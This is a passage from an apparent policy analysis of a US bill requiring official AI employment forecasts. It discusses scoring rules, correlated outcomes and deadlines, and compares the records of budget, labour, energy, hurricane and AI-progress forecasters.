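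The official forecaster could get the worse score if the outcome is 100,000 and still have given the more sensible forecast. If there really was a large chance of a sharp fall, the wider range was worth the worse score, just as fire insurance can be worth buying even if the house doesn't burn down. A single outcome can't show which forecast was more sensible, though an average over many outcomes could show which forecaster judges such risks better.

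The result also depends on how the Secretary compares the two forecasts. Lower scores are better. If one occupation falls to 70,000 and a similar one stays at 100,000, the official forecaster's score is 46% lower than the trend's in one case and 67% higher in the other. Averaging those percentages makes the official forecasts look about 10% worse. But their average score is 50, compared with 77.5 for the trend, so they were clearly better.

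Dividing one average score by the other would avoid that mistake, but Gneiting and Raftery warn that relative scores like this are generally improper, even when the underlying rule is proper. For one common version, the advantage of misstating one's beliefs becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows, but there might not be many under the bill. Subtracting the trend's score is safer because the official forecaster can't change that score by changing her own range, so she keeps the same reason to be honest.

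Under the bill, the official forecaster picks the benchmark, so she could choose a weak one. An overconfident trend model with a very narrow range, for example, is easy to beat when employment moves sharply. The bill limits this by requiring her to publish the benchmark and its method along with her own forecast, so she can't swap it once the outcome is known. An outsider who thinks the benchmark is too easy can also publish a better one on the same day, but it would still be better for somebody else to choose the official one.

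The bill requires a proper scoring rule without naming one, and the choice of rule can decide which forecast wins. Bracher and colleagues use two proper rules to compare two forecasts of a count, such as hospital beds needed. One forecast is centred on 60 and the other on 80, and the outcome is 190. The forecast centred on 60 gets the better logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability given to the exact outcome, because it was more spread out and gave 190 slightly more probability. The forecast centred on 80 gets the better weighted interval score because it was closer to the outcome. A hospital planning for the pessimistic case would have prepared 128 beds using the forecast centred on 80, and 118 using the other.

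Even with the interval score, the department would have to choose units. If it scored in jobs, a 5% miss in an occupation with 1.5 million workers would count fifty times as much as a 5% miss in one with 30,000. If it scored in percentage changes, the two misses would count equally. Either could be reasonable, but the department should decide before it knows who would benefit from the choice.

### Fifteen occupations, one surprise

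With 15 occupations and three time periods, each annual report would contain at least 45 forecasts, but they would not be independent. If AI agents became much more reliable in 2029, employers might need fewer bookkeepers, paralegals and customer service staff at the same time. A forecaster who had underestimated AI would then be wrong about most of the occupations for the same reason.

A standard formula gives a rough estimate of how much information is lost when occupations' scores are correlated. If every pair of occupations has scores with correlation *r*, the average of *n* scores is only as informative as the average of n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. For 15 occupations, that is about four independent scores if the correlation is 0.2, and fewer than two if it is 0.5. Nobody knows what the correlation would be, but the Secretary would choose occupations partly because AI might affect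 them, which probably raises it.

Calibration is hard to judge for the same reason. If the occupations were independent and the forecaster well calibrated, about nine of the 15 outcomes should fall inside their ranges. Three or fewer would do so only about once in 500 tries, so a result that bad would be strong evidence of overconfidence. But if the occupations moved in perfect step, all 15 outcomes would fall inside the ranges 60% of the time and all 15 would fall outside 40% of the time, even with a perfectly calibrated forecaster, so 15 misses could be bad luck.

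Epidemic forecasters have the same difficulty, since a new wave of infection can raise deaths in many places at once. Bracher and colleagues note that the most common test of whether one forecaster is really better than another has no widely accepted extension to forecasts that depend on each other. Later annual reports would help only partly, because their forecast periods overlap. A four-year forecast from 2029 and another from 2030 share three years.

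The Secretary could reduce this problem by choosing more than the minimum of fifteen occupations and including some, such as electricians or nurses, that a surprise in office software would affect differently. The forecaster could also add conditional forecasts, which the bill allows, such as one range for bookkeepers if most accounting firms use AI agents by 2031 and another if they don't. Readers could then see whether the forecaster had understood how adoption would affect jobs, even if the adoption forecast turned out badly wrong. The prize competition would also help, because its six-monthly questions would provide more outcomes to score, and sooner.

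### Forecasts that nobody would have to score

The bill's deadlines would leave many of the longest forecasts without a score. The requirement to forecast ends five years after the bill becomes law, and the requirement to score ends after ten years. If the same text became law on 1 January 2028, the Secretary would have 240 days to choose the occupations, and the first report would be due six months later, at the end of February 2029. If the department met each deadline on the last day, it would publish four reports before the forecasting requirement ended on 1 January 2033.

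| Report published | 2-year period ends | 4-year period ends | 8-year period ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2029 | February 2031 | February 2033 | February 2037 |
| February 2030 | February 2032 | February 2034 | February 2038 |
| February 2031 | February 2033 | February 2035 | February 2039 |
| February 2032 | February 2034 | February 2036 | February 2040 |

The requirement to score forecasts would end on 1 January 2038. Of the eight-year forecasts, only those in the first report would have ended by then, and the department would have little time to score them. If it took its full 120 days to do so, it would need the official employment data by early September 2037, about six months after the forecast period ended. With 15 occupations, at least 45 of the 180 forecasts would never need a score, all of them eight-year forecasts.

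That gap is strange because people disagree most about AI over an eight-year period, which is also close to the horizon that matters to a 17-year-old choosing a degree. Forecasters have less reason to take care over their eight-year ranges if they know nobody has to check them. Outsiders could still score the forecasts if they kept copies, since the duty to maintain the archive would end at the same time as the duty to score. Congress could fix this cheaply by requiring both to continue for about 13 years.

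Congress would also have very little evidence when it decided whether to continue the programme. The bill requires a report after four years, by 1 January 2032 in this example, on how well the forecasting is working. By then only the two-year forecasts from the first report could have scores. That would give 15 results, equivalent to perhaps two to four independent ones. The first four-year forecasts would reach their end date in February 2033, about two months after the forecasting requirement had ended.

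### Recessions and other shocks

The bill would require forecasters to leave out of their ranges any future "acute shocks" that are unrelated to AI's economic effects, such as recessions, wars and pandemics. If the Secretary of Labor decides that such a shock has meaningfully distorted an evaluation, the Secretary would have to try to adjust the results and explain how.

A forecast made in 2018 of hotel receptionist employment in 2020 would have been badly wrong for reasons unrelated to AI. Recessions can cause errors like this. They began in the United States in 1990, 2001, 2007 and 2020, so an eight-year forecast will often cover one.

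But to make the adjustment, someone has to estimate how many people would have had jobs without the shock, and nobody can observe that. In the earlier example, where employment in an occupation fell to 70,000, if the Secretary attributes 15,000 of the lost jobs to a recession, the adjusted outcome is 85,000 and the official forecaster's score improves from 75 to 25. If the Secretary attributes 30,000 to the recession, the adjusted outcome is 100,000 and the trend forecast wins instead. Any adjustment of more than 23,000 would change the winner.

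This brings back the problem of attribution that the forecasts otherwise avoid. Employers might use a recession to replace staff with software, so the recession and AI would both have caused those job losses. A recession could also begin with a collapse in AI investment, and officials would then have to argue about whether it was "unrelated" to AI. The evidence so far is hard to interpret even without a recession. At the July hearing, the economist Liya Palagashvili said that hiring of young workers in the most exposed fields had slowed, but that some of this may have started before the major generative AI models came out, Roll Call reported.

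The Secretary is a member of the president's cabinet and would have a political interest in the result. Under the bill, the Secretary chooses the occupations, can choose the forecaster, decides whether a shock has distorted the scores, adjusts them and publishes them. An administration that had promised AI would create jobs might want to attribute losses to a recession. The adjustment can also undermine the scoring rule. Under a proper rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, but only if the forecast can't influence the outcome it is scored against. An official who makes the adjustment after seeing the forecast could move the outcome towards it.

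The public would have some protection, because anyone could quickly calculate the unadjusted interval score from the official ranges and the employment data, which would both be available. The bill should also require the department to publish the unadjusted score beside the adjusted one. It could also assign the adjustment to a body outside the department, or set the method before the forecasts are made.

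### What a good score could miss

Carol Rogers, who directs the Indiana Business Research Center, supports the bill but doubts that the data are ready for it. In testimony for the July hearing (*Written Testimony of Carol O. Rogers*, 2026), she pointed out that the government updates its occupation codes and employment projections much more slowly than AI is changing the work. An occupation can look stable in the statistics long after AI has changed what people in it do.

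An official forecaster could get an excellent score for predicting the number of jobs in an occupation without predicting how the work will change, which is what a student most needs to know. If the number of paralegals stays within the forecast range while AI takes over most of the document review, the forecast is correct, but a paralegal course built around document review would be a poor choice. Rogers wants BLS to study tasks and skills as well, using O\*NET, a federal database of what each occupation involves, and more frequent surveys of employers.

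Wages can also move differently from employment. In Indiana, job postings have fallen by 41% since 2022 in AI-exposed occupations and by 35% in less exposed ones, but advertised wages have grown by 16% in the exposed occupations and by 11% in the others. Rogers interprets this as a repricing of work more than a mass loss of jobs. Section 301 would require forecasts of employment only, so a forecaster could predict the number of jobs well without predicting wages.

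Slow-changing occupation codes could make forecasts harder to score. If the government splits or merges an occupation during an eight-year forecast, statisticians will have to reconstruct the old category before anyone can determine the outcome. Rogers thinks the government should make more use of the quarterly records of jobs and earnings that states collect for unemployment insurance. Palagashvili urged Congress to add occupations to these records. That would give scorers faster data, though Rogers warns that definitions and coding practices differ between states.

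The bill doesn't offer much money for this work. It would authorise $18 million for the forecasts over five fiscal years, or $3.6 million a year, and another $6 million for the prize competition. Fiscal year 2026, the first of the five, has already ended. Rogers told the senators that, judging by similar projects she has worked on, the funding for BLS's forecasts was unlikely to be enough and that they should treat it as "a floor". She was also worried about the consequences of mistakes, because states would have to consider the forecasts when they draw up the lists of occupations that guide federal training money.

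## How accurate official forecasts have been in other fields

Official economic forecasts have usually been about as accurate as the average private forecast, and both tend to fail when the economy changes direction. Energy agencies underestimated solar power for years, partly because of assumptions that people forecasting AI might also make. Hurricane forecasts have become much more accurate, although a private AI model now predicts storm paths better than the official forecasters.

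### Public finances

In March 2023, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) forecast that the British government would borrow £85 billion in 2024-25. The OBR raised its forecast to £87 billion in March 2024, just before the financial year began, but the government went on to borrow £152 billion.

The main cause, according to the OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026), was the energy price shock that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Inflation and interest rates stayed high for longer than the OBR expected, which raised spending on benefits and debt interest. But inflation also raises tax receipts, because people earn and spend more in cash terms. Adding up the OBR's figures shows how much each cause contributed to the error in the March 2023 forecast.

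| Difference from forecast (£ billion) | Spending | Tax and other receipts | Borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic surprises | +40 | +68 | −28 |
| Later policy decisions | +32 | −22 | +54 |
| Other forecasting differences | +29 | −10 | +39 |
| Total, including reclassifications | +101 | +35 | +66 |

The economic surprises would have reduced borrowing if the government had kept to its plans. Instead, it cut National Insurance, a tax on earnings, and gave departments more money. Inflation probably contributed to the extra spending, since it had eroded departments' cash budgets. Still, the OBR has to take government policy as given, so blaming it for the £54 billion would be unfair.

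The £39 billion is harder to excuse. For example, the OBR overestimated how much of their investment budgets departments would leave unspent, as it had the year before. It also overestimated how much income tax people would pay through self-assessment. The same calculation for the March 2024 forecast gives £39 billion again, so an extra year of information didn't reduce this part of the error.

Outside forecasters did better than the OBR on the economy but not on borrowing, though one year of outcomes isn't enough to show who is better. In early 2023, their average forecast for 2024 was 1.0% growth and 2.4% inflation, the OBR's was 1.8% and 0.9%, and the outcomes were 1.1% and 2.5%. The outsiders underestimated borrowing by slightly more than the OBR did, even though, unlike the OBR, they were legally free to guess what ministers would do. A year later, the OBR was closer on growth and the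 outsiders were closer on inflation and borrowing.

The OBR changed its models after the energy shock. In March 2022, it had assumed that knock-on effects, such as workers winning higher wages, would add 25% to the direct effect of energy prices on inflation. It later concluded from the shock that the right figure was closer to 50%.

A forecast can also be right by luck. In July 2020, the OBR published a central scenario in which borrowing settled at around 5% of GDP. Borrowing in 2024-25 was 5.2%. But spending was £216 billion higher than in the scenario and receipts were £180 billion higher. These errors mostly cancelled out, so judging the scenario on borrowing alone would make it look much more accurate than it was.

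The OBR's productivity forecasts show a much more persistent bias. From 2010, it repeatedly expected growth to return towards its rate before the financial crisis, about 2% a year. It cut the forecast by a large amount in 2017 and cut it again in 2025. Even on the revised official figures, growth averaged only 1.0% a year between 2010 and 2024. Expecting a recovery was reasonable in 2010, after a deep recession, but became less so each time the recovery didn't happen.

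The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) has a longer record on the US budget. In its latest review, CBO (2026) found that since the 1980s its projections for the coming budget year had missed revenue by an average of 6%, spending by 3%, and the deficit by 1.1% of GDP. It overestimated the deficit about two-thirds of the time, but its errors nearly cancelled out, leaving an average bias of 0.2% of GDP.

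These scores also include the effects of some policy changes that CBO doesn't try to predict. In June 2024, it projected $76 billion of customs duties for 2025, but the government collected $195 billion because the new administration raised tariffs. CBO counts the difference as an error, and without customs duties, its error on the 2025 deficit falls from $214 billion to $95 billion. CBO removes the estimated effects of new laws before it calculates its errors, but it usually leaves in the effects of administrative decisions because they are hard to separate from everything else.

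### Growth and recessions

CBO also compares its economic forecasts with the administration's and with the Blue Chip consensus, an average of about 50 private forecasts. CBO (2025) added another private survey. In the previous edition, CBO (2023) reported that its two-year growth forecasts since 1980 had a typical error of 1.3 percentage points, the same as the Blue Chip's and slightly smaller than the administration's 1.5. CBO's accuracy differed significantly from the Blue Chip's in two of 16 comparisons, and each was more accurate in one of the two.

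Private forecasters often make the same mistakes as official ones. The Congressional Budget Office's (CBO's) five-year forecasts of short-term interest rates were too high by an average of 1.2 percentage points, and those of the Blue Chip consensus of private forecasters were too high by 1.3. Neither foresaw how far rates would fall or how long they would stay low. A reader who compared CBO's forecasts only with the Blue Chip's would have missed the problem. This is one reason to compare forecasts with a simple rule as well as with other experts' forecasts. Even a rule that rates would stay where they were might have exposed the error.

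Forecasters also missed three changes in the trend of US productivity growth. Growth slowed in 1974, from 2.8% a year to about 1.5%, and forecasts for the late 1970s were too optimistic. In 1997 it sped up to more than 3%, mostly because of information technology and heavy investment in it, and forecasters underestimated it for several years. In 2006 growth slowed again, to 1.4%.

The 1997 change is the closest precedent for what AI might do to official growth forecasts. It suggests that forecasters would be slow to notice an AI boom, since CBO says such shifts become easy to identify only several years later. But it doesn't suggest that they should simply assume faster growth, because a forecaster who concluded in 2005 that technology had permanently raised productivity growth to 3% would have been wrong almost immediately.

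Recessions are even harder to predict. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) studied growth forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. Private forecasters had predicted only five of 153 recessions by April of the year before. Official forecasts were almost identical to private ones, so publishing them gave people little extra warning.

A good forecaster can still miss a recession. If the chance of a recession next year is 20% and she has to give one number, she should predict growth. She would miss every recession that began with those odds, and the problem would be the single number, which hides the 20% risk. But An and colleagues also found that forecasters underestimated the depth of recessions until the year was almost over. By then the forecasters had plenty of evidence and were too slow to use it.

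The best evidence that an official forecaster can beat the private sector comes from the Federal Reserve. *Federal Reserve Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates* (Romer and Romer, 2000) compared inflation forecasts by the Fed's staff with leading commercial forecasts, mostly from the 1970s and 1980s. Someone with access to both would have done best to use the Fed's and practically ignore the commercial ones. Romer and Romer thought the Fed probably did better because it put far more resources into forecasting than any company did.

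The public couldn't use those forecasts at the time, because the Fed kept them secret for about five years. The advantage also shrank over time, and *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation* (D'Agostino and Whelan, 2008) found that between 1992 and 2001 the Fed's staff were better only at forecasting inflation, and only over very short periods. According to CBO, the forecasts the Fed does publish are about as accurate as CBO's own.

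An AI forecasting office might therefore beat private forecasters for a while if it had more staff or better data. It could get better data by requiring AI companies to report how much firms use their systems, for example. But the economic record offers little evidence that a government's forecasts are better just because they are official.

### Jobs

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has made large errors in both directions. In 1989, it projected that US employment would reach about 136 million in 2000, but it reached about 146 million. In 2001, it projected almost 168 million for 2010, but the actual figure was about 143 million, slightly lower than in 2000.

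The second error came mostly from a shock, because BLS's method assumes full employment and 2010 came just after the worst recession since the 1930s. One projection was too low and the other too high, so they don't show a consistent bias, but two outcomes are far too few to rule one out.

A student choosing a career cares less about total employment than about which occupations will grow fastest. *Evaluating the 1996–2006 employment projections* (Wyatt, 2010), a review published in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' own journal, found that the agency's projections were more accurate than simple forecasting rules. The largest problems came from the housing bubble and the rise in oil prices, which BLS had not foreseen.

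This is mildly encouraging for the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which would require a similar comparison. The internet spread through American offices between 1996 and 2006, and the BLS method still beat the naive rules. But unemployment was low in both years, which suited the full-employment assumption. The internet also changed most occupations slowly enough for BLS to pick up the trend in its next projections. If AI changed them much faster, the agency would have less time to correct its projections.

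### Solar power

Energy agencies badly underestimated the growth of solar power, a technology that was getting cheaper and spreading quickly. In 2009, the world had 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, and the International Energy Agency, which advises mostly rich countries on energy, projected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that level in 2016 (The Economist, 2024, *The exponential growth of solar power will change the world*) and had 1,419 gigawatts by 2023. Even Greenpeace's projection of 921 gigawatts by 2030 was too low.

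The IEA repeatedly raised its projections during the 2010s, but solar power kept growing faster than projected. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the energy department's statistical agency, also repeatedly underestimated American solar power. These repeated errors were a bias rather than bad luck, and they came largely from the way the agencies made their projections.

Both agencies based their main projections on existing policy. The EIA's reference case generally follows current law, so when a tax credit for solar power was due to shrink after 2016, the EIA assumed that it would. Congress extended the credit in December 2015. Agencies can defend this rule for the same reasons CBO can, but governments were much more likely to renew support for solar power than to end it all at once, so following current law pushed the projections down more often than up.

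The agencies also underestimated how quickly solar power would get cheaper. The price of solar panels has fallen by roughly 20% each time the world's total capacity has doubled. At that rate, growth from 23 to 244 gigawatts (about 3.4 doublings) would cut the price by 53%, and growth from 23 to 1,419 gigawatts (about six doublings) would cut it by 73%. A forecaster who expects few installations will therefore expect high prices, and the high prices will seem to justify expecting few installations.

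Finally, the IEA assumed in its projections that growth would slow sharply. Its 2009 figure implied that capacity would grow by about 12% a year until 2030, but capacity grew by about 34% a year up to 2023. Fast growth does have to slow eventually, but the IEA repeatedly expected the slowdown within the next few years.

The IEA could reply that these were projections of what would happen under stated policies, not forecasts. That would excuse the part of the error that came from new subsidies but not the cost estimates, because projecting the effects of current policy still requires estimating how cheap panels will become under it.

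An official AI forecaster could easily repeat these mistakes. BLS already assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace, and a rule against predicting new policy would stop a forecaster from anticipating new subsidies or restrictions. AI may have a similar feedback loop, in which lower prices attract more customers, whose spending pays for further improvements.

But the comparison with solar power works better for the cost and use of AI than for its effect on jobs. A gigawatt of solar panels produces about as much electricity wherever the sunshine is similar, and nobody has to be retrained to use it. AI that is twice as capable won't necessarily replace twice as many bookkeepers, because employers still have to reorganise the work around it. A forecaster could underestimate AI's capabilities as badly as the IEA underestimated solar power and still overestimate the number of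 jobs lost.

Solar power is famous because it beat the forecasts, but other technologies have fallen short of theirs. In the early 1970s, the US Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to have about 1,000 nuclear reactors by 2000, when it actually had just over 100. So a government shouldn't raise every technology forecast by a fixed amount on the assumption that officials are too cautious. It should check whether its recent forecasts were too high or too low. If its AI forecasts were too low four years in a row, it would have good reason to change the method before publishing a fifth.

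### Hurricanes

The US National Hurricane Center has one of the best records of any official forecaster. Every six hours during a storm, it forecasts the storm's position and wind speed up to five days ahead. After each season, it compares these forecasts with the best reconstruction of what happened. Its *Forecast Verification* (2005) pages have error records for storm paths back to 1970 and for wind speeds back to 1990. Anyone can download the *Forecast Verification* database, which lists the error of each forecast.

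Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season*, write that errors in the US National Hurricane Center's forecasts of storm paths one to three days ahead have fallen by about 75% over the past couple of decades. Errors four and five days ahead have fallen by 60% to 70%. In the Atlantic in 2025, the average forecast was off by 20 nautical miles after 12 hours and 162 after five days. In 2024, the centre set accuracy records for every forecast period, according to Cangialosi and Martinez (2025), in *Forecast Verification Report 2024 Hurricane Season*.

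The centre also compares its forecasts with those of a simple model, because errors may have fallen only because recent storms were easier to predict. The model uses data on how past storms behaved and how the current one is moving, but none on the surrounding atmosphere. In 2025, the centre's two-day forecasts of Atlantic storm paths had errors 72% smaller than the simple model's.

This comparison was especially useful for wind speeds. The centre's errors in 2025 were larger than in the previous couple of years, but the corresponding simple model showed that the storms were about 50% harder to predict than average, according to Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin's *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview*. Allowing for that, 2025 was one of the centre's best years. An employment forecaster could likewise compare her errors with those from simply continuing the past trend, to tell whether she had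 become worse or the labour market had become harder to predict.

The records also show smaller biases. In 2025, Atlantic forecasts tended to put storms too far to the northeast, and the gap grew with time. The centre's probabilities that a storm would form were mostly well calibrated, but in the seven-day outlook, storms formed somewhat more often than the lowest probabilities implied.

Even so, the official forecast no longer predicts a storm's path better than its best private rival. In the Atlantic in 2025, Google DeepMind's model was slightly more accurate up to three days ahead. The meteorologist Michael Lowry reported in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) that the gap widened in 2026. Up to 6 September, DeepMind's errors five days ahead in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific were as much as 30% smaller than the official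 forecast's. The two were about equally accurate on wind speeds. Google DeepMind (2026) found that its model's three-day forecasts were, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

The centre accepts slightly larger errors in exchange for forecasts that change less from one update to the next. A mayor who orders an evacuation at noon doesn't want the predicted path to shift away from the city at six and back again at midnight. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's forecasts had the smallest overall error but changed more between updates than the centre's. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre, thought the official forecast had settled on the right path sooner.

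Forecasters at the centre also began using the AI models in 2025. An official forecaster can be useful without producing the most accurate raw prediction, by combining the best predictions available, including private ones, and taking responsibility for the warning. Whether this justifies the loss of accuracy depends on how much a steady forecast helps people, which average errors don't measure.

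Weather forecasters improve partly because they quickly find out whether they were right. The centre issued 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025, a quiet year, and most covered several points in time, the first 12 hours ahead. The PREPARE Act would require at least 45 employment forecasts a year, but the forecaster would wait two years for the first results.

Weather also follows the same physics every year. Forecasters can still learn something about a storm in 2026 from a mistake about one in 1995, and decades of old weather data are still useful for training new models. The relationship between AI and employment is much less stable. Data on how firms used chatbots in 2024 may be little help in predicting what they will do with agents that can work alone for a week. A published AI forecast might also change what employers and students do, while a weather forecast has no effect on the storm.

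Forecasts of AI capabilities could come closer to meeting these conditions. A forecaster could predict how the next few systems will score on a set of tests, find out within months and try again. But researchers have to replace the tests once AI systems get nearly everything right, which makes a long record hard to build. Good short-term forecasts also wouldn't show that the same forecaster could predict employment eight years ahead. Even the hurricane centre's errors are about eight times as large for forecasts five days ahead as for those 12 hours ahead.

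## How well AI progress and its economic effects have been forecast

Forecasters, including people with excellent records on other subjects, have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve. There is much less evidence on forecasts of AI's economic effects, because hardly any have reached their end date. Economists also disagree widely about those effects, even when they assume equally capable AI.

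### The 2022 tournament

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people forecast threats to humanity and related trends such as AI progress. Some were experts on these subjects, and others were *superforecasters*, people who had been among the most accurate in earlier forecasting contests. By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known, and the organisers reported them in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Four of the 38 were about how well AI systems would do on difficult tests.

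| What happened | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These four outcomes all depended on AI models improving quickly, so it is fairer to count the low forecasts as one large mistake than as four. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would occur, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500.

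The superforecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, they were about as accurate as the experts, and both groups did far better than educated members of the public. A government that hired forecasters for their overall record could still get bad forecasts of AI.

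The scores are also little help in deciding whose long-term forecasts to trust, because participants who did best on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about the risks to humanity by 2100 than those who did worst.

### The expert panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer project from the same institute. It regularly surveys 339 experts from universities, AI companies and policy organisations, along with superforecasters and the public. Most of its questions run to 2030 or later, but AI progress has already exceeded some of the forecasts.

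In August and September 2025, experts surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) answered a question about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, of which only one had been solved. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve another, or substantially help to, by 2040, and a quarter of the experts put the chance below 30%. For 2030, the median was 20%, according to AIgazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the six still unsolved, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, Live Science reported.

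The panel also forecast scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The median expert expected AI to reach 75% on the three easier tiers by 2030. On Tier 4, the hardest, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). AI has therefore almost certainly passed 75% on the easier tiers, about four years earlier than the median expert expected.

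The panel also forecast a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% *time horizon* as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in 50% of attempts. The panel forecast the stricter 80% time horizon. The best model's was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

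### Trend lines and expert judgement

The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours almost exactly matches METR's original trend, in which time horizons doubled every seven months. At that rate, a horizon of 1.5 hours in April would grow to about 3.4 hours by the end of December. If it doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach about 7.6 hours.

There was already evidence for the faster trend by early 2026. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from around that time, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months, and predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. In November 2026, METR estimated the doubling time at about 3.6 months, so extending the trend would have been more accurate than predicting a slowdown, at least for 2026.

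But a forecaster still has to choose which trend to extend. The best 50% horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the long-run trend of doubling every seven months would have taken it to about seven hours by November 2026. That forecast would have been far too low, as METR found horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

The results of the 2022 tournament support simple rules more broadly. Individual forecasters did not beat a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it didn't beat the trend rule either. The institute points out that many of the 38 questions were about rare events or things that change slowly, which simple rules tend to predict well. A no-change rule would have done very badly on AI benchmarks.

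People close to the data have sometimes forecast well. *Best AI time horizon by August 2026*, a prediction-market page, includes an informal poll of about a dozen METR staff on the 50% horizon at the end of 2026. On average, they gave a 68% chance that it would exceed 16 hours and a 29% chance that it would exceed 32. METR's November figure of 27 hours fits those odds well.

Forecasters did worse at predicting how much AI would speed up its own development. METR estimated that by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial speed-up, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had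 expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that two strong models surprised its author, and that the next ones did too. As with the solar forecasts, a run of errors in one direction suggests that forecasters are adjusting too little each time.

Always predicting fast progress would also have led to errors. AI did better on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, than the combined forecast from a 2025 survey of 413 forecasters. Three staff members at the AI Futures Project, a group known for expecting fast progress, finished 10th, 16th and 41st in the survey. However, the group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that they overestimated progress on two other benchmarks, one of software engineering and one of AI research.

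### When a test runs out

A benchmark becomes *saturated* when AI systems get nearly everything right. Saturation can make a bad forecast look good. Suppose a forecaster predicts that the best score on a test will be 95% in 2028, and AI reaches 97% within six months. In 2028 her error will be only two percentage points, although she was wrong by well over a year about when AI would reach that score.

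When a harder test replaces an AI benchmark, the new scores aren't comparable with the old ones, so there is no long trend line to extend, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. A forecaster in 2025 couldn't predict benchmark scores for the AI systems of 2035, because nobody had yet written a test hard enough for them.

A test can change even when its name stays the same. Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, corrected errors in 42% of the problems in June 2026, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The 5% score from July 2025 and the 97.6% score from September 2026 therefore come from different versions. The corrections can't explain most of that rise, but they could easily affect whether a forecast of, say, 60% by a certain date was right.

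METR's time horizon avoids part of this problem by putting easy and hard tasks on a single scale of human working time, but it still needs tasks that the best models fail. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reported that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks. Almost any sensible forecast would have fallen inside that range. Requiring a higher success rate keeps the measure useful for somewhat longer. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, accepts that Mythos had solved nearly all of METR's tasks at the 50% level but notes that there was still plenty of room for improvement at 80%.

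The units used to measure AI also make forecasts hard to score. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does. Going from 5% to 10% on a test may be a bigger or smaller advance than going from 90% to 95%. A scorer can still check whether the forecast number was right, but can't say how far wrong it was in terms of what AI can do.

Human scores used as a benchmark for AI can go out of date. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports that the statistician Nate Silver predicted AI would take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably drawn level with skilled humans on its own benchmark, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among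 the Machines*. Cowen's prediction therefore looks much closer than Silver's. But Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the result because the human forecasts in the benchmark date from 2024. The objection is fair, although Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells the services of superforecasters.

Forecasters can choose questions that will still be informative when the answer arrives. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI research would speed up threefold. They said they would learn little if AI beat humans on a benchmark of day-long research tasks, since many already expected that by 2027. They would learn more from evidence that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, which would raise their estimates to about 20%.

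An official forecaster could also copy a method from the statisticians who measure inflation. When they change the basket of goods, they price both the old and new baskets for the same period to link the two series. A testing body could run the same AI models on the old and new benchmarks before retiring the old one, and publish the conversion method before anyone knows which forecasts it will favour.

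### What economists expect

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked five groups what AI would do to the US economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours, and only 147 of the 4,866 experts invited finished it. The economists who finished were younger and more likely to be European than those invited, so the researchers reweighted their answers.

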